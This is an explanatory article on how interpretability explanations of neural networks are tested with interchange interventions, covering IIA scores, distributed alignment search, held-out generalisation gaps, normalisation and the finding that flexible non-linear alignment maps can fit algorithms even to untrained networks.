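# Testing interpretability explanations on held-out counterfactual interventions

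## Interchange interventions and how an explanation is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, transforms that list arithmetically, layer by layer, and produces an answer from the last layer. The numbers in between are called its activations, or internal state. Anyone with access to the network can print all of them, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. An interpretability explanation is a claim that the network's arithmetic carries out a simpler algorithm, with steps a person can follow.

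Such a claim needs a test, because an algorithm can give the same answers as the network even if it has nothing to do with how the network computes them. In the usual test, researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input, and let the computation finish. The explanation gains support if the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory behind this test in *Causal Abstraction* and argue that many interpretability methods fit within it.

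### What it means to implement an algorithm

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of the others. An intervention overrides one variable's rule by holding that variable at a chosen value, then recomputes everything downstream. Algorithms and neural networks are both causal models in this sense. The network's variables are its thousands of neurons, while the algorithm, called the high-level model, has a handful of named variables.

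Take a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the answer is True if (x1 = x2) has the same truth value as (x3 = x4). So (A, A, B, B) gives True, because both pairs match. (A, B, C, A) also gives True, because neither does. (A, A, B, C) gives False. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- B1 is True if x1 = x2.
- B2 is True if x3 = x4.
- The answer is True if B1 = B2.

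A different algorithm could pass x1 forward unchanged, do all the comparisons in the last step, and still give the same answers on every input. Checking the network's answers therefore cannot distinguish between the two algorithms.

Claiming that the network implements the first algorithm requires an alignment map, which assigns each high-level variable a part of the network's internal state and specifies which settings of that part count as True and which as False. Under the exact definition of causal abstraction, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, given that alignment, if two procedures produce the same result for every input and every intervention that has a translation. The first procedure is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention first, perform it in the algorithm, and run the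 algorithm.

Most settings of a group of neurons never occur on any input, and nobody knows what they would mean in the algorithm's terms. The interchange intervention avoids this problem by inserting only states that some real input produces. The input whose run the experimenter edits is the base input, and the input that supplies the inserted state is the source input. If the neurons for B1 are in the state they have when the network reads (C, A, B, B), that state stands for the value the algorithm gives B1 on (C, A, B, B), which is False. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) argue for using such interventions on the grounds that the input and the high-level model together determine what the state means. If two inputs produce exactly the same internal state but the algorithm gives B1 different values on them,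 the abstraction fails for that alignment.

### One swap by hand

Geiger and colleagues build a network for hierarchical equality by choosing its weights themselves. A smaller network on the same plan is enough to follow a swap with pencil and paper. Let A, B and C enter as the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The first layer has four neurons, each of which outputs a difference if it is positive and zero otherwise:

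h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)  
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)  
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)  
h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

The sum p = h1 + h2 is the distance between the first two objects, and it is zero exactly when they match. The sum q = h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes

z = |p − q| − 0.9(p + q)

and answers False if z is above zero, True otherwise. If just one pair matches, z is a tenth of the other pair's distance, which is positive. In all other cases here it is zero or negative. (The formula in *Causal Abstraction* has the same shape, but its True and False outputs need exchanging before it gives the right answers.)

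The alignment map assigns B1 to neurons h1 and h2, and B2 to h3 and h4. We swap B1, using (A, A, B, C) as the base and (C, A, B, B) as the source.

| Run | B1 | B2 | Algorithm's answer | h1, h2, h3, h4 | z | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base (A, A, B, C) | True | False | False | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | False |
| Source (C, A, B, B) | False | True | False | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | False |
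| Base, with B1 from the source | False | False | True | 2, 0, 0, 1 | −1.7 | True |

In the algorithm, B1 changes from True to False while B2 keeps its base value of False. The two are now equal, so the answer becomes True. In the network, the first two neurons take the values 2 and 0 from the source run, and the other two keep the values 0 and 1 from the base run. That makes p = 2 and q = 1, so z = 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 and the network also outputs True. Both inputs give False without the swap, so the network could not have reached True by copying either original answer. Swaps like this are more informative than swaps where the predicted answer matches the base answer.

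With three possible objects in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source for a swap of one variable, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources for a swap of both variables. Geiger and colleagues supply code that checks the agreement for their hand-built network, and the agreement holds in every case.

### The score

Networks that learn from data rarely agree with a tidy algorithm on every swap. Researchers therefore report how often the two agree. Write N(b | V ← s) for the network's answer on base b after the part of its state that the alignment gives to variable V has taken its value from source s. Write H(b | V ← s) for the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Let P be a probability distribution over triples of base, source and variable. The interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

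IIA(P) = Σ P(b, s, V) × match(b, s, V)

where the sum runs over all triples, and match is 1 if N(b | V ← s) = H(b | V ← s) and 0 if not. In other words, it is the share of swaps drawn from P on which network and algorithm give the same answer. V can also stand for several variables at once, each with its own source.

Suppose every pair drawn from P uses the same input as both base and source. Then every swap replaces a state with itself, so N(b | V ← b) is N(b), the network's ordinary answer, and H(b | V ← b) is H(b), the algorithm's ordinary answer. If the algorithm solves the task, H(b) is the correct label, and IIA is the share of inputs that the network gets right. Ordinary task accuracy is therefore a special case of IIA, and an undemanding one because it doesn't measure anything about internal states. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect task accuracy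 and imperfect IIA.

The formula compares only final answers, so it cannot detect mistakes in parts of the algorithm that never affect them. It also averages over swaps, which can hide a small class of swaps that always fail. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative from Beckers and co-authors that takes the largest disagreement over all interventions. This is much stricter, because a single bad swap is enough to produce a bad score.

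Pîslar and colleagues provide an example of middling scores. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, until it could add three numbers X, Y and Z perfectly, then tested how much of the addition was done by each layer. Up to layer 4, high-level models that keep the three numbers separate scored well. By layer 11, the only one that fitted had the complete sum as its variable. In between, the model that adds X and Y first did better than those that start with another pair, but it was only partly accurate, and the change from one state to the next was gradual. The model whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, but it specifies nothing about the order of the steps, so almost no result could contradict it. A high IIA is therefore more informative when the algorithm being tested has more structure.

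### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network, two neurons encode B1 and nothing else. Learned networks are usually less tidy, and one neuron may partly encode several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this difficulty with a two-neuron network for logical AND, though hierarchical equality illustrates it equally well.

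Suppose a network holds the two distances p and q in two neurons, but mixes them:

u = 0.8p − 0.6q  
v = 0.6p + 0.8q

This is a rotation by about 37 degrees. Suppose also that the later weights undo the rotation before they compute z. The base from the table has p = 0 and q = 1, so u = −0.6 and v = 0.8. The source has p = 2 and q = 0, so u = 1.6 and v = 1.2. An experimenter guesses that u holds B1, because u depends more on p than on q, and copies u = 1.6 from the source into the base run. The later weights now recover p = 1.76 and q = −0.32, a distance no input could produce. They give z ≈ 0.78, so the network answers False. The algorithm predicts True, so on this evidence the explanation looks wrong.

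Only the choice of neuron was wrong. Rotating both states back by 37 degrees turns the base state into (0, 1) and the source state into (2, 0). Replacing the first number of the base state with that of the source gives (2, 1), and rotating forward again gives u = 1 and v = 2. The network then computes z = −1.7 and answers True.

Here the right angle was known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The procedure runs as follows.

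1. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions each high-level variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source and record the activations at that layer, h_base and h_source.
3. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which re-expresses them along new axes. R starts from an arbitrary setting.
4. In the rotated base state, overwrite the dimensions assigned to the variable with the corresponding dimensions of the rotated source state. Leave the others alone.
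5. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the network's own axes, and let the base run continue to an answer.
6. Perform the same swap in the algorithm, take its answer as the target, and measure how far the network's output probabilities are from it (with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification).
7. Adjust R by gradient descent to shrink that distance, and repeat over many base and source pairs.

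Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula. If M keeps the variable's dimensions and sets the rest to zero, and I is the identity matrix, the new state is

h_new = R⁻¹ ( (I − M) R h_base + M R h_source ).

The network's weights and the algorithm both stay frozen, so training changes only the hypothesis about where the network represents the algorithm's variables. Because the training targets come from the algorithm, DAS optimizes for the rotation under which the algorithm best fits the network's behavior on the training swaps. This is reasonable for a search method, but it means that a high score on those swaps is partly a result of the search.

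Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples and solved it perfectly. In the first layer, the algorithm with both B1 and B2 reached an IIA of 1.00 in the best setting. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Chance is 0.50, since the two answers are equally common in the data. In the third layer, the same algorithm scored at most 0.53, which suggests that this layer no longer stores the two comparisons separately. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of x1 solves the task equally well but stayed near chance in the first layer, so the swaps distinguished two explanations that ordinary testing could not. These scores are IIA on the training swaps, from the best of three runs; the paper's appendix also plots accuracy on unseen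 pairs generated in the same way.

Their second experiment suggests that a variable's name can misdescribe what a network stores, even when the alignment is perfect. They fine-tuned Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a perfect alignment (1.00) for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then searched within the dimensions DAS had assigned to this variable and found that these split almost perfectly into a part for each word (IIA of 0.97 to 0.98). The network seems to store the two words side by side there, with no separate record of the relation. The same check on hierarchical equality gave chance accuracy, so that network does seem to store whether the objects match rather than which objects they are.

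They also ran DAS on random, untrained networks that perform no better than chance on the task. DAS found no good alignment in small networks, but IIA began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, even though these networks had learned no algorithm. A rotation is a fairly restrictive alignment map, and the paper notes that any invertible, differentiable function could replace it, including far more flexible non-linear ones.

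### Language models and circuits

Hierarchical equality is convenient because one can list all the inputs. Much of the work on language models uses a task almost as simple, indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary", the name that appeared only once. Kevin Wang and co-authors studied how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Interchange interventions apply directly to this task. With the prompt above as the base, the source might be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, which makes "John" the right next word. If some internal state records which name came up twice, copying that state from the source into the base should change the network's answer from "Mary" to "John".

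Explanations of this task are often circuits, subsets of the network's components and connections that are said to produce the behaviour. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour under intervention. Researchers commonly measure a circuit's faithfulness by overwriting everything outside the circuit, for instance with activations from other prompts, and checking how much of the behaviour remains. For a high-level model, Pîslar and colleagues use IIA to measure faithfulness.

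### Which swaps go into the average

The distribution P in the formula can determine the result, even when the network, algorithm and alignment stay the same. Suppose someone aligns B1 in the four-neuron network with h1 alone, forgetting h2. This is a mistake, because h1 is zero when x1 is smaller than x2, just as it is when they are equal. Over all pairs of inputs with equal weight, the IIA is 67%. One failure is the base (A, A, B, C) with the source (A, C, B, B). Here h1 is zero in both, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs False where the algorithm predicts True. But the IIA is 100% if the base and source are always the same input. It is also 100% if the experimenter happens to draw only inputs in which x1 is at least as large as x2, since h2 is then always zero and leaving it out makes no difference.

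Published scores involve the same kind of choice, though it is often less visible. The IIA formula in the DAS paper gives every combination of inputs equal weight, but for the paper's hierarchical equality results, Geiger and colleagues used data sets that balanced the two answers and mixed swaps of one variable with swaps of both. That choice is sensible, because objects drawn at random would seldom match, but another team could make a different one.

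The exact definition of causal abstraction requires agreement on every intervention in its domain, but a graded score requires someone to choose how to weight the interventions. Pîslar and colleagues state that causal abstraction does not specify which ones to evaluate. The argument for interchange interventions limits the choice to states that real inputs produce, but it leaves open which inputs to pair, which variables to swap and how many to swap at a time. An explanation's IIA therefore depends on the chosen distribution of swaps and can be very different on another distribution.

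## What can be held out, and how the gap is measured

An explanation's build distribution is the distribution of swaps that researchers draw from to find, train or select it. A held-out distribution is one they don't use for any of those steps, including choosing among candidate layers and positions. The strength of the test depends on how the held-out swaps differ from the build swaps.

### Six levels of novelty

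*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes an indirect object identification task. The high-level model for this task has two variables, the repeated name and its position. In the earlier prompt about Mary and John, the repeated name is John and its position is second. The table uses this task to illustrate six ways held-out swaps can be new, ordered roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

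| What is new | Build swaps | Held-out swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs from the same generator | A random 80% of the base and source pairs | The other 20% |
| Names or content words | Prompts about Mary, John, Anna and Tom | Prompts about four other people |
| Templates or phrasings | "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" | "Mary and John had an argument, and later John apologised to" |
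| Combinations of variable values | John repeated only from first position, Mary from either | John repeated from second position |
| Sets of variables changed together | Position or name, one at a time | Both at once, each from its own source |
| Kind of intervention | States copied from another prompt | States replaced by their average over many prompts |

An ordinary random split of generated data covers only the first row. In hierarchical equality, for example, if a random 80% of the 6,561 pairs of base and source go into the build set, it is practically certain that all 81 inputs appear there, so the test pairs are new only as pairings. Splitting the inputs before pairing them is stricter. Holding out 16 inputs leaves 65² = 4,225 pairs for building and gives 16² = 256 test pairs in which both inputs are new. The other 2,080 pairs mix old and new inputs and belong in neither set.

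The same limit applies to any generator that fills templates from a fixed list of names, because a random split puts every name in both the training and test sets. Natural data are a little different. In ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, a new question usually has new content words, although the format stays the same. Muratore and Mathis (2026) ran swaps on ARC in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* and removed four test questions whose text appeared among the training questions.

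A test on generated data reaches the second row only if the researcher deliberately splits the names between training and test sets. Mueller and colleagues do this for indirect object identification, with a private test set whose names and objects appear in none of the public sets. New names matter most when the alignment map is flexible enough to fit each name separately. The same paper's arithmetic task has six templates, so a researcher could also fit an alignment on five and test it on the sixth.

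*Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) tests new combinations in image recognition. It uses a benchmark in which a model sees pictures from before and after an action and has to name the action. In one test the action is opening a drawer, but the training pictures showed only doors being opened and drawers being closed. Another test uses classes of object that never appeared in training. For an interpretability explanation, new combinations test whether the variables are separate. If a network stores position and name in different parts of its state, an alignment that works for each should also work for a held-out pairing of the two.

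A test can also hold out interventions that change several variables together. In hierarchical equality, a researcher could build an alignment on swaps of B1 or B2 alone and test it on swaps of both. Swapping B1 might slightly disturb the state that represents B2, and vice versa. Each disturbance could be too small to change an answer on its own, but the two together could be large enough.

The last row covers changes to the operation. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over many prompts, while counterfactual ablation replaces it with the activation from one altered prompt, as an interchange intervention does. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with mean ablation scored worse under counterfactual ablation. Muratore and Mathis instead took alignments trained only on swaps, froze them, and added a small controller that writes a computed state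 into the same dimensions with no source prompt. With a DAS alignment, the network gave the requested answer on 81.7% of held-out requests, compared with 94.8% when they trained the alignment and controller together. The controller has its own training data, so this is only partly a held-out test, but it suggests that success at copying states does not fully carry over to writing them.

### Why a good fit does not extend by itself

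A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, uses a very small network to show what can go wrong. The network has two binary inputs, X1 and X2. It copies X1 into an intermediate variable X3 and X3 into the output, and X2 has no effect on the output. The high-level model is a chain in which Y1 sets Y2 and Y2 sets the answer. The alignment map correctly assigns Y2 to X3 but assigns Y1 to X2 instead of X1.

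Suppose that only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The explanation then passes every check, with an IIA of 100%. After a swap of Y2, the network outputs the source's X1 while the algorithm predicts the source's X2, and these are equal in all four pairs of base and source. Adding the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives 16 pairs and lowers the IIA to 50%, because the explanation fails for every source whose two inputs differ. On a held-out distribution with only such sources, the IIA is 0%.

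A commenter generalized this construction. For any network and any explanation that holds on n inputs, someone can build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs under every intervention but differently on one more. In the author's restatement, the second network applies the old rule to inputs 1 to n and, from input n + 1 onwards, gives an answer that the explanation excludes. No test on the first n inputs can distinguish the two networks, so a perfect score on those inputs guarantees nothing about the next one.

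The author replied that this was unsurprising, and that researchers need assumptions to rule out such networks and should think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. The post's main complaint, however, is that the explanation is already wrong on (0, 0) and (1, 1), because it names X2 as the cause of the output when the cause is X1, and that the failure on (1, 0) only reveals this mistake.

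Another comment defended explanations that hold only on narrow distributions, provided they state the condition, which here is X1 = X2. The author agreed that the condition makes the predictions correct but not that it makes the explanation a good one. Pîslar and colleagues build similar conditions into their explanations of GPT-2 small. Their combined models assign each input to one of several algorithms, or to a trivial one with no internal structure if none fits. The researchers report how many inputs the non-trivial algorithms cover at each level of IIA, and covering more inputs generally lowers the IIA. From the IIA alone, a reader could not tell how many difficult inputs the explanation had left out.

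The network with a special rule for input n + 1 is contrived, and few people would expect training to produce it. But the argument does mark the limit of what sampling can establish. Let P be the build distribution, Q another distribution, and c the largest value of Q(swap) / P(swap) over all swaps that Q can draw. Then

1 − IIA(Q) ≤ c × (1 − IIA(P)),

because no failing swap is more than c times as common under Q as under P. Suppose the IIA is 98% on the build distribution, and Q consists of one type of swap that makes up a tenth of it. Then c is 10, and the explanation can fail on at most 20% of those swaps. If Q includes swaps that P never draws, c is infinite and the inequality says nothing. Fresh pairs from the same generator therefore come with a statistical guarantee, and swaps outside its range do not.

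### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between two scores:

gap = IIA(P_build) − IIA(P_held-out).

The build-distribution score and the held-out score both need fresh samples. If the build-distribution score came from the swaps used in training, the difference between the two would also include overfitting to those pairs. In an invented example, an alignment scores 96% on its training pairs, 92% on 500 fresh pairs from the build distribution, and 71% on 500 held-out pairs. Overfitting accounts for 96 − 92 = 4 points, and the generalisation gap is 92 − 71 = 21 points.

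Five hundred pairs are only a sample, so the gap needs an interval. For independent pairs, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 500 ) ≈ 0.0236,

or about 2.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 4.6 points. The gap therefore lies somewhere between 16.4 and 25.6 points, and chance in drawing the pairs is a very unlikely explanation for all of it.

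Real test sets are often smaller. On one of the tasks that Muratore and Mathis use, the benchmark scores 122 pairs, so each pair is worth 0.8 points. With 122 pairs in each sample, the interval around the invented gap would be about 9.4 points either way. Muratore and Mathis's repeated training runs on this task typically differ by a point or so, but every run is scored on the same 122 pairs, so that spread leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of pairs. At an IIA of 90%, that uncertainty alone is about 5.3 points either way.

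The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Fifty prompts can form 2,450 ordered pairs of different prompts, but one unusual prompt affects 98 of them, so the formula gives an interval that is too narrow. For their science questions, Muratore and Mathis avoided this by using each of 1,178 questions only once, in 589 test pairs. When prompts recur, a researcher can estimate the interval by resampling prompts instead of pairs. Pairs that share a template have the same problem on a larger scale. Five hundred pairs from one new template can give a precise IIA for that template, but they count as only one observation about new templates in general.

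### When the network fails too

A fall in IIA does not always count against the explanation. Held-out prompts may be harder, and if the network gets many of them wrong without any intervention, an algorithm that predicts correct answers will disagree with the network for that reason alone.

Muratore and Mathis give an example in which an explanation fails on questions the network mostly answers correctly. They trained alignments for the position of the correct option in four-choice questions, using gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, and options labelled with capital letters. They then froze the alignments and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both base and source, every trained alignment scored 100%. With digits in the base, the network followed the source on only 45.3 to 49.3% of swaps, even though it answered 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly without intervention.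 With digits in the source and the original labels in the base, it followed the source on 92.4 to 95.8% of swaps. They conclude that the alignment still picks out the position in the source run, but that on digit-labelled prompts the network's answer does not depend on this part of its state alone. The test changed only the labels, which puts it near the weak end of the scale, but it still showed that the explanation is incomplete.

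The unedited accuracy of 95.0% made that diagnosis possible. When the network's accuracy falls along with the IIA, researchers have two common options.

One option is to keep only inputs that the network answers correctly. Mueller and colleagues drop a pair if the network gets either the base or the source wrong, which leaves 122 of 150 test pairs for gemma-2-2b in the four-choice task. This filter removes a real source of confusion, but it also removes evidence. If a network gets an input wrong, it is not successfully carrying out an algorithm that gets the input right, and a complete explanation should account for that. Filtering can also make two distributions harder to compare. If it removes 2% of the build pairs and 40% of the held-out pairs, the remaining held-out pairs are probably the easy ones.

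On the science questions, the benchmark's filtered score hides a difference of almost 14 points in how well two alignments follow the network when it is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained the alignments on questions of which gemma-2-2b answers 79.7% correctly, without removing the rest. They then counted how often the edited network gave the same answer that the unedited network gave to the source question, right or wrong. An alignment trained on the correct answers did so on 92.4% of all test pairs, but on only 72.1% of the 111 pairs whose source question the network gets wrong. An alignment trained on the network's own answer probabilities reached 94.8% and 85.9%. On the filtered score, the alignment trained on correct answers was slightly ahead, by 71.5% to 70.0%, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. Scoring against the network's own answers avoids the filter, but it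 works only if those answers reveal the value of the variable.

The other option is to keep every pair and report the network's unedited accuracy alongside the IIA. But readers can't tell from these two averages whether the network's errors and the failed swaps occur on the same pairs. Suppose the network answers both inputs correctly on 75% of the held-out pairs in the invented example, where the IIA is 71%. If all the successful swaps are among those pairs, the IIA on them is 71/75, or about 95%, and the explanation is nearly perfect where the network answers correctly. If every swap on the other 25% also succeeds, only 46 of the 75 remain, and the IIA on them is about 61%. Both cases would give the same published averages. Reporting the IIA with and without the filter, and the number of pairs it removes, would distinguish them with almost no extra work.

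### Chance level and normalisation

An IIA also means little unless it is compared with the score from leaving the network unedited. Muratore and Mathis report this baseline for the two variables in indirect object identification. For the position of the repeated name, the baseline is 33.3% and their run of DAS scores 79.0%. For the identity of the repeated name, the baseline is 100.0% and DAS scores 98.8%, which is worse than no intervention even though it is the higher of the two DAS scores. The identity baseline is so high because changing this variable is not supposed to change which name the network outputs, so every swap that has no effect counts as a success.

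In the four-choice task, the baseline is 33.3%, the score with no intervention, rather than the 25% expected from picking an answer at random. The benchmark averages over three intervention families with equal weight: one changes the position of the correct option, one changes only the labels, and one changes both. When only the labels differ, the position is the same in base and source, so the unedited answer is already the predicted one. Leaving the model unedited succeeds on that family and fails on the other two. A held-out set with a different mixture of families would have a different baseline, and part of any gap could come from the mixture. Each score should therefore be reported with its own chance level, and reporting a separate score for each family is safer still.

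Normalisation puts both limits into the score. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues place faithfulness on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score with the whole network ablated, and the ceiling is the score of the full network. For IIA, a reasonable floor is the score with no intervention, and a reasonable ceiling is the share of pairs on which the unedited network gets both inputs right. This ceiling is only a convention. A swap can succeed on a pair where the unedited network got an input wrong, so the normalised score can exceed 1.

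The same raw gap can give very different normalised gaps. In the invented example, let the floor be 33% for the build pairs and 50% for the held-out pairs, and let the build ceiling be 98%. The build score is then (92 − 33) / (98 − 33) ≈ 0.91. If the network's accuracy stays at 98% on the held-out pairs, their score is (71 − 50) / (98 − 50) ≈ 0.44 and the normalised gap is 0.47, so the explanation has largely failed on those pairs. If the network's accuracy falls to 75%, the held-out score is (71 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 0.84 and the normalised gap is only 0.07, because the network's lower accuracy accounts for most of the 21-point raw gap.

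Dividing by a small range also magnifies the sampling error. Even if the floors and ceilings were known exactly, the interval around the gap of 0.07 would extend about 0.16 either way, so 500 pairs are too few to show that any gap remains. For the identity of the repeated name, the floor and ceiling are both close to 100%, so the range is almost zero. The benchmark therefore scores indirect object identification differently, by comparing how strongly the network prefers one name over the other with the preference that the high-level model predicts. This method can detect changes too small to alter the answer.

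## Flexible alignment maps that fit without explaining

DAS looks for a rotation, but an alignment map can be any invertible function, meaning one that re-expresses the network's state in new coordinates from which the original state can be recovered exactly. More general maps are useful because a network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can reach an IIA of 100% on almost any network that solves the task.

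### The theorem

The theorem concerns an algorithm and a network that solve the same task. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the neurons makes the network give that answer without a tie.
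4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five hold, there is an alignment map under which the network agrees with the algorithm on every interchange intervention, including swaps of several variables at once and swaps whose source run itself contains a swap. IIA is then 100% on the build distribution and on any held-out distribution. A held-out test can therefore show that a particular map, fitted to a limited number of swaps, fails on others, but it can never show that no suitable map exists.

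The hand-built four-neuron network for hierarchical equality breaks the second assumption, and the conclusion fails for it. The inputs (A, A, B, B) and (B, B, C, C) both set all four neurons to zero. The rival algorithm carries x1 forward and does all the comparing at the end. With (C, B, A, A) as the base and (A, A, B, B) as the source, it receives A as its first object, which doesn't match the B in second place, so it answers False. It answers True when the source is (B, B, C, C), because it then receives B. Both sources put the network in the same state, so under any map it gives the same answer after both swaps, and one of those answers must be wrong.

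Trained networks may not lose information so cleanly. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, almost surely meet the second assumption when their weights are random, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their own small trained network and found no two that produced the same state. They repeated the check with ten random seeds and got the same result. The third assumption can fail because some language models may have words they can never output, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

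### How the proof works

The proof builds a map that turns each state the network can reach into a code in which every coordinate alone identifies the input. If the inputs are numbered and the code is simplified to two coordinates, with B1 assigned to the first, input 12 has the code (12, 12) and input 57 has the code (57, 57). The first coordinate stands for True if the first two objects of that input match.

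Swapping B1, with input 12 as the base and input 57 as the source, produces the code (57, 12). No real input has this code, so the map's designer can choose which network state it stands for. The code identifies both the base and the source, so the designer can work out what the algorithm would answer. If that answer is True, the designer picks a state from which the remaining layers output True. The third assumption guarantees that at least one such state exists, and there are infinitely many more around it because a small change to the state doesn't alter the output. The 81 inputs give 81 × 80 = 6,480 mixed codes, and the designer can assign each one a different network state, which keeps the map invertible. The spare neuron in the fourth assumption ensures that some coordinate still identifies the base even when a swap replaces every variable in the layer.

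This map is a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs, looks up the algorithm's prediction, and inserts a state that makes the network output it. The table itself compares the objects. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", because the map requires perfect information about the network's states and about what the later layers do with them. They add that the theorem does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs if it were.

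The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap. In these runs the map can't affect the output, because the state returns to the network unchanged, so the network itself has to give the algorithm's answer. But an IIA test usually pairs different inputs and includes few such runs or none. On swaps between different inputs, the same construction would work even for a network that fails the task completely.

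### Fitting a network that has learned nothing

To find out whether such maps are learnable, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best group of them. The linear map is the one DAS uses. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which splits the state into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b)  
b′ = b + G(a′)

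where F and G are ordinary small neural networks. However complicated F and G are, subtraction undoes the step: b = b′ − G(a′), and then a = a′ − F(b). Stacking more of these layers makes the map more flexible.

On hierarchical equality, they trained each map on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered over 99% of inputs correctly. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes B1 and B2 scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible map, its scores were close to perfect in every layer. Whether the third layer seems to store the two comparisons separately therefore depends on which maps one allows.

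They then applied the maps to networks with random weights, which had not learned to compare anything. In the first layer, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% by chance.

The results are starker for Pythia, a family of openly available language models with checkpoints from throughout their training. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm had a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The maps could edit half the dimensions of the middle layer, and each trained for two passes over a million swaps. Only the two larger of the four model sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) learn the task, yet the maps aligned all four sizes perfectly with the algorithm when the weights were random. The maps could also align the fully trained 31 and 70 million parameter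 models, which fail the task, though less accurately than the untrained versions. The authors suspect that the states of these small models become so similar late in training that the map has trouble extracting the information it needs.

The 410 million parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. The linear map's IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

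Learning these maps took some effort. On the smallest untrained model, the training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before it suddenly fell. When the authors repeated the work on five versions of the trained 410 million parameter model, each with a different seed, one that had learned the task was hard to align, which they attributed to insufficient tuning. These difficulties affect the person fitting the map, but they do little to protect readers from being misled by the published score.

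### Networks whose algorithm is known

A high score on an untrained network is embarrassing, but researchers rarely try to explain untrained networks. A more practical worry is that a flexible map might support the wrong algorithm on a network that works. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a task on six objects, where the answer is True if

(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6).

One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes the two bracketed conditions and checks whether either holds. Another, And-Or, computes whether x3 = x4 and, separately, whether x1 = x2 or x5 = x6, then checks that both hold. The two algorithms give the same output for every input but use different intermediate variables.

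The authors trained one network so that its second layer would carry the variables of And-Or-And, by making it respond correctly to swaps during its own training. They trained another in the same way for And-Or. Both answered more than 99.9% of inputs correctly. These are the IIAs from the second layer:

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
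| And-Or-And | Linear | Perfect | About 75% |
| And-Or-And | Reversible | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| And-Or | Linear | About 65% | Perfect |
| And-Or | Reversible | Perfect | Perfect |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times. The reversible map fit both algorithms on both networks, so its score didn't show which one the network had learned. This is probably the paper's most useful evidence for choosing a map, because the experimenters knew the answer in advance. One weakness is that a network trained to carry one set of variables could still keep a trace of the other.

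### Familiar names and new names

All the scores above come from held-out swaps, so ordinary overfitting to the training pairs cannot explain them. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared no sentences but did share names, so the test ranks near the bottom of the scale of novelty.

In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeat the experiment on the 410 million parameter model with one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing. The outcome changes for the untrained model:

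| Pythia, 410 million parameters | Map | New sentences, familiar names | New names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | Reversible | Near-perfect | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Reversible | Perfect | Perfect |
| Fully trained | Linear | Close to perfect | Reasonably high |

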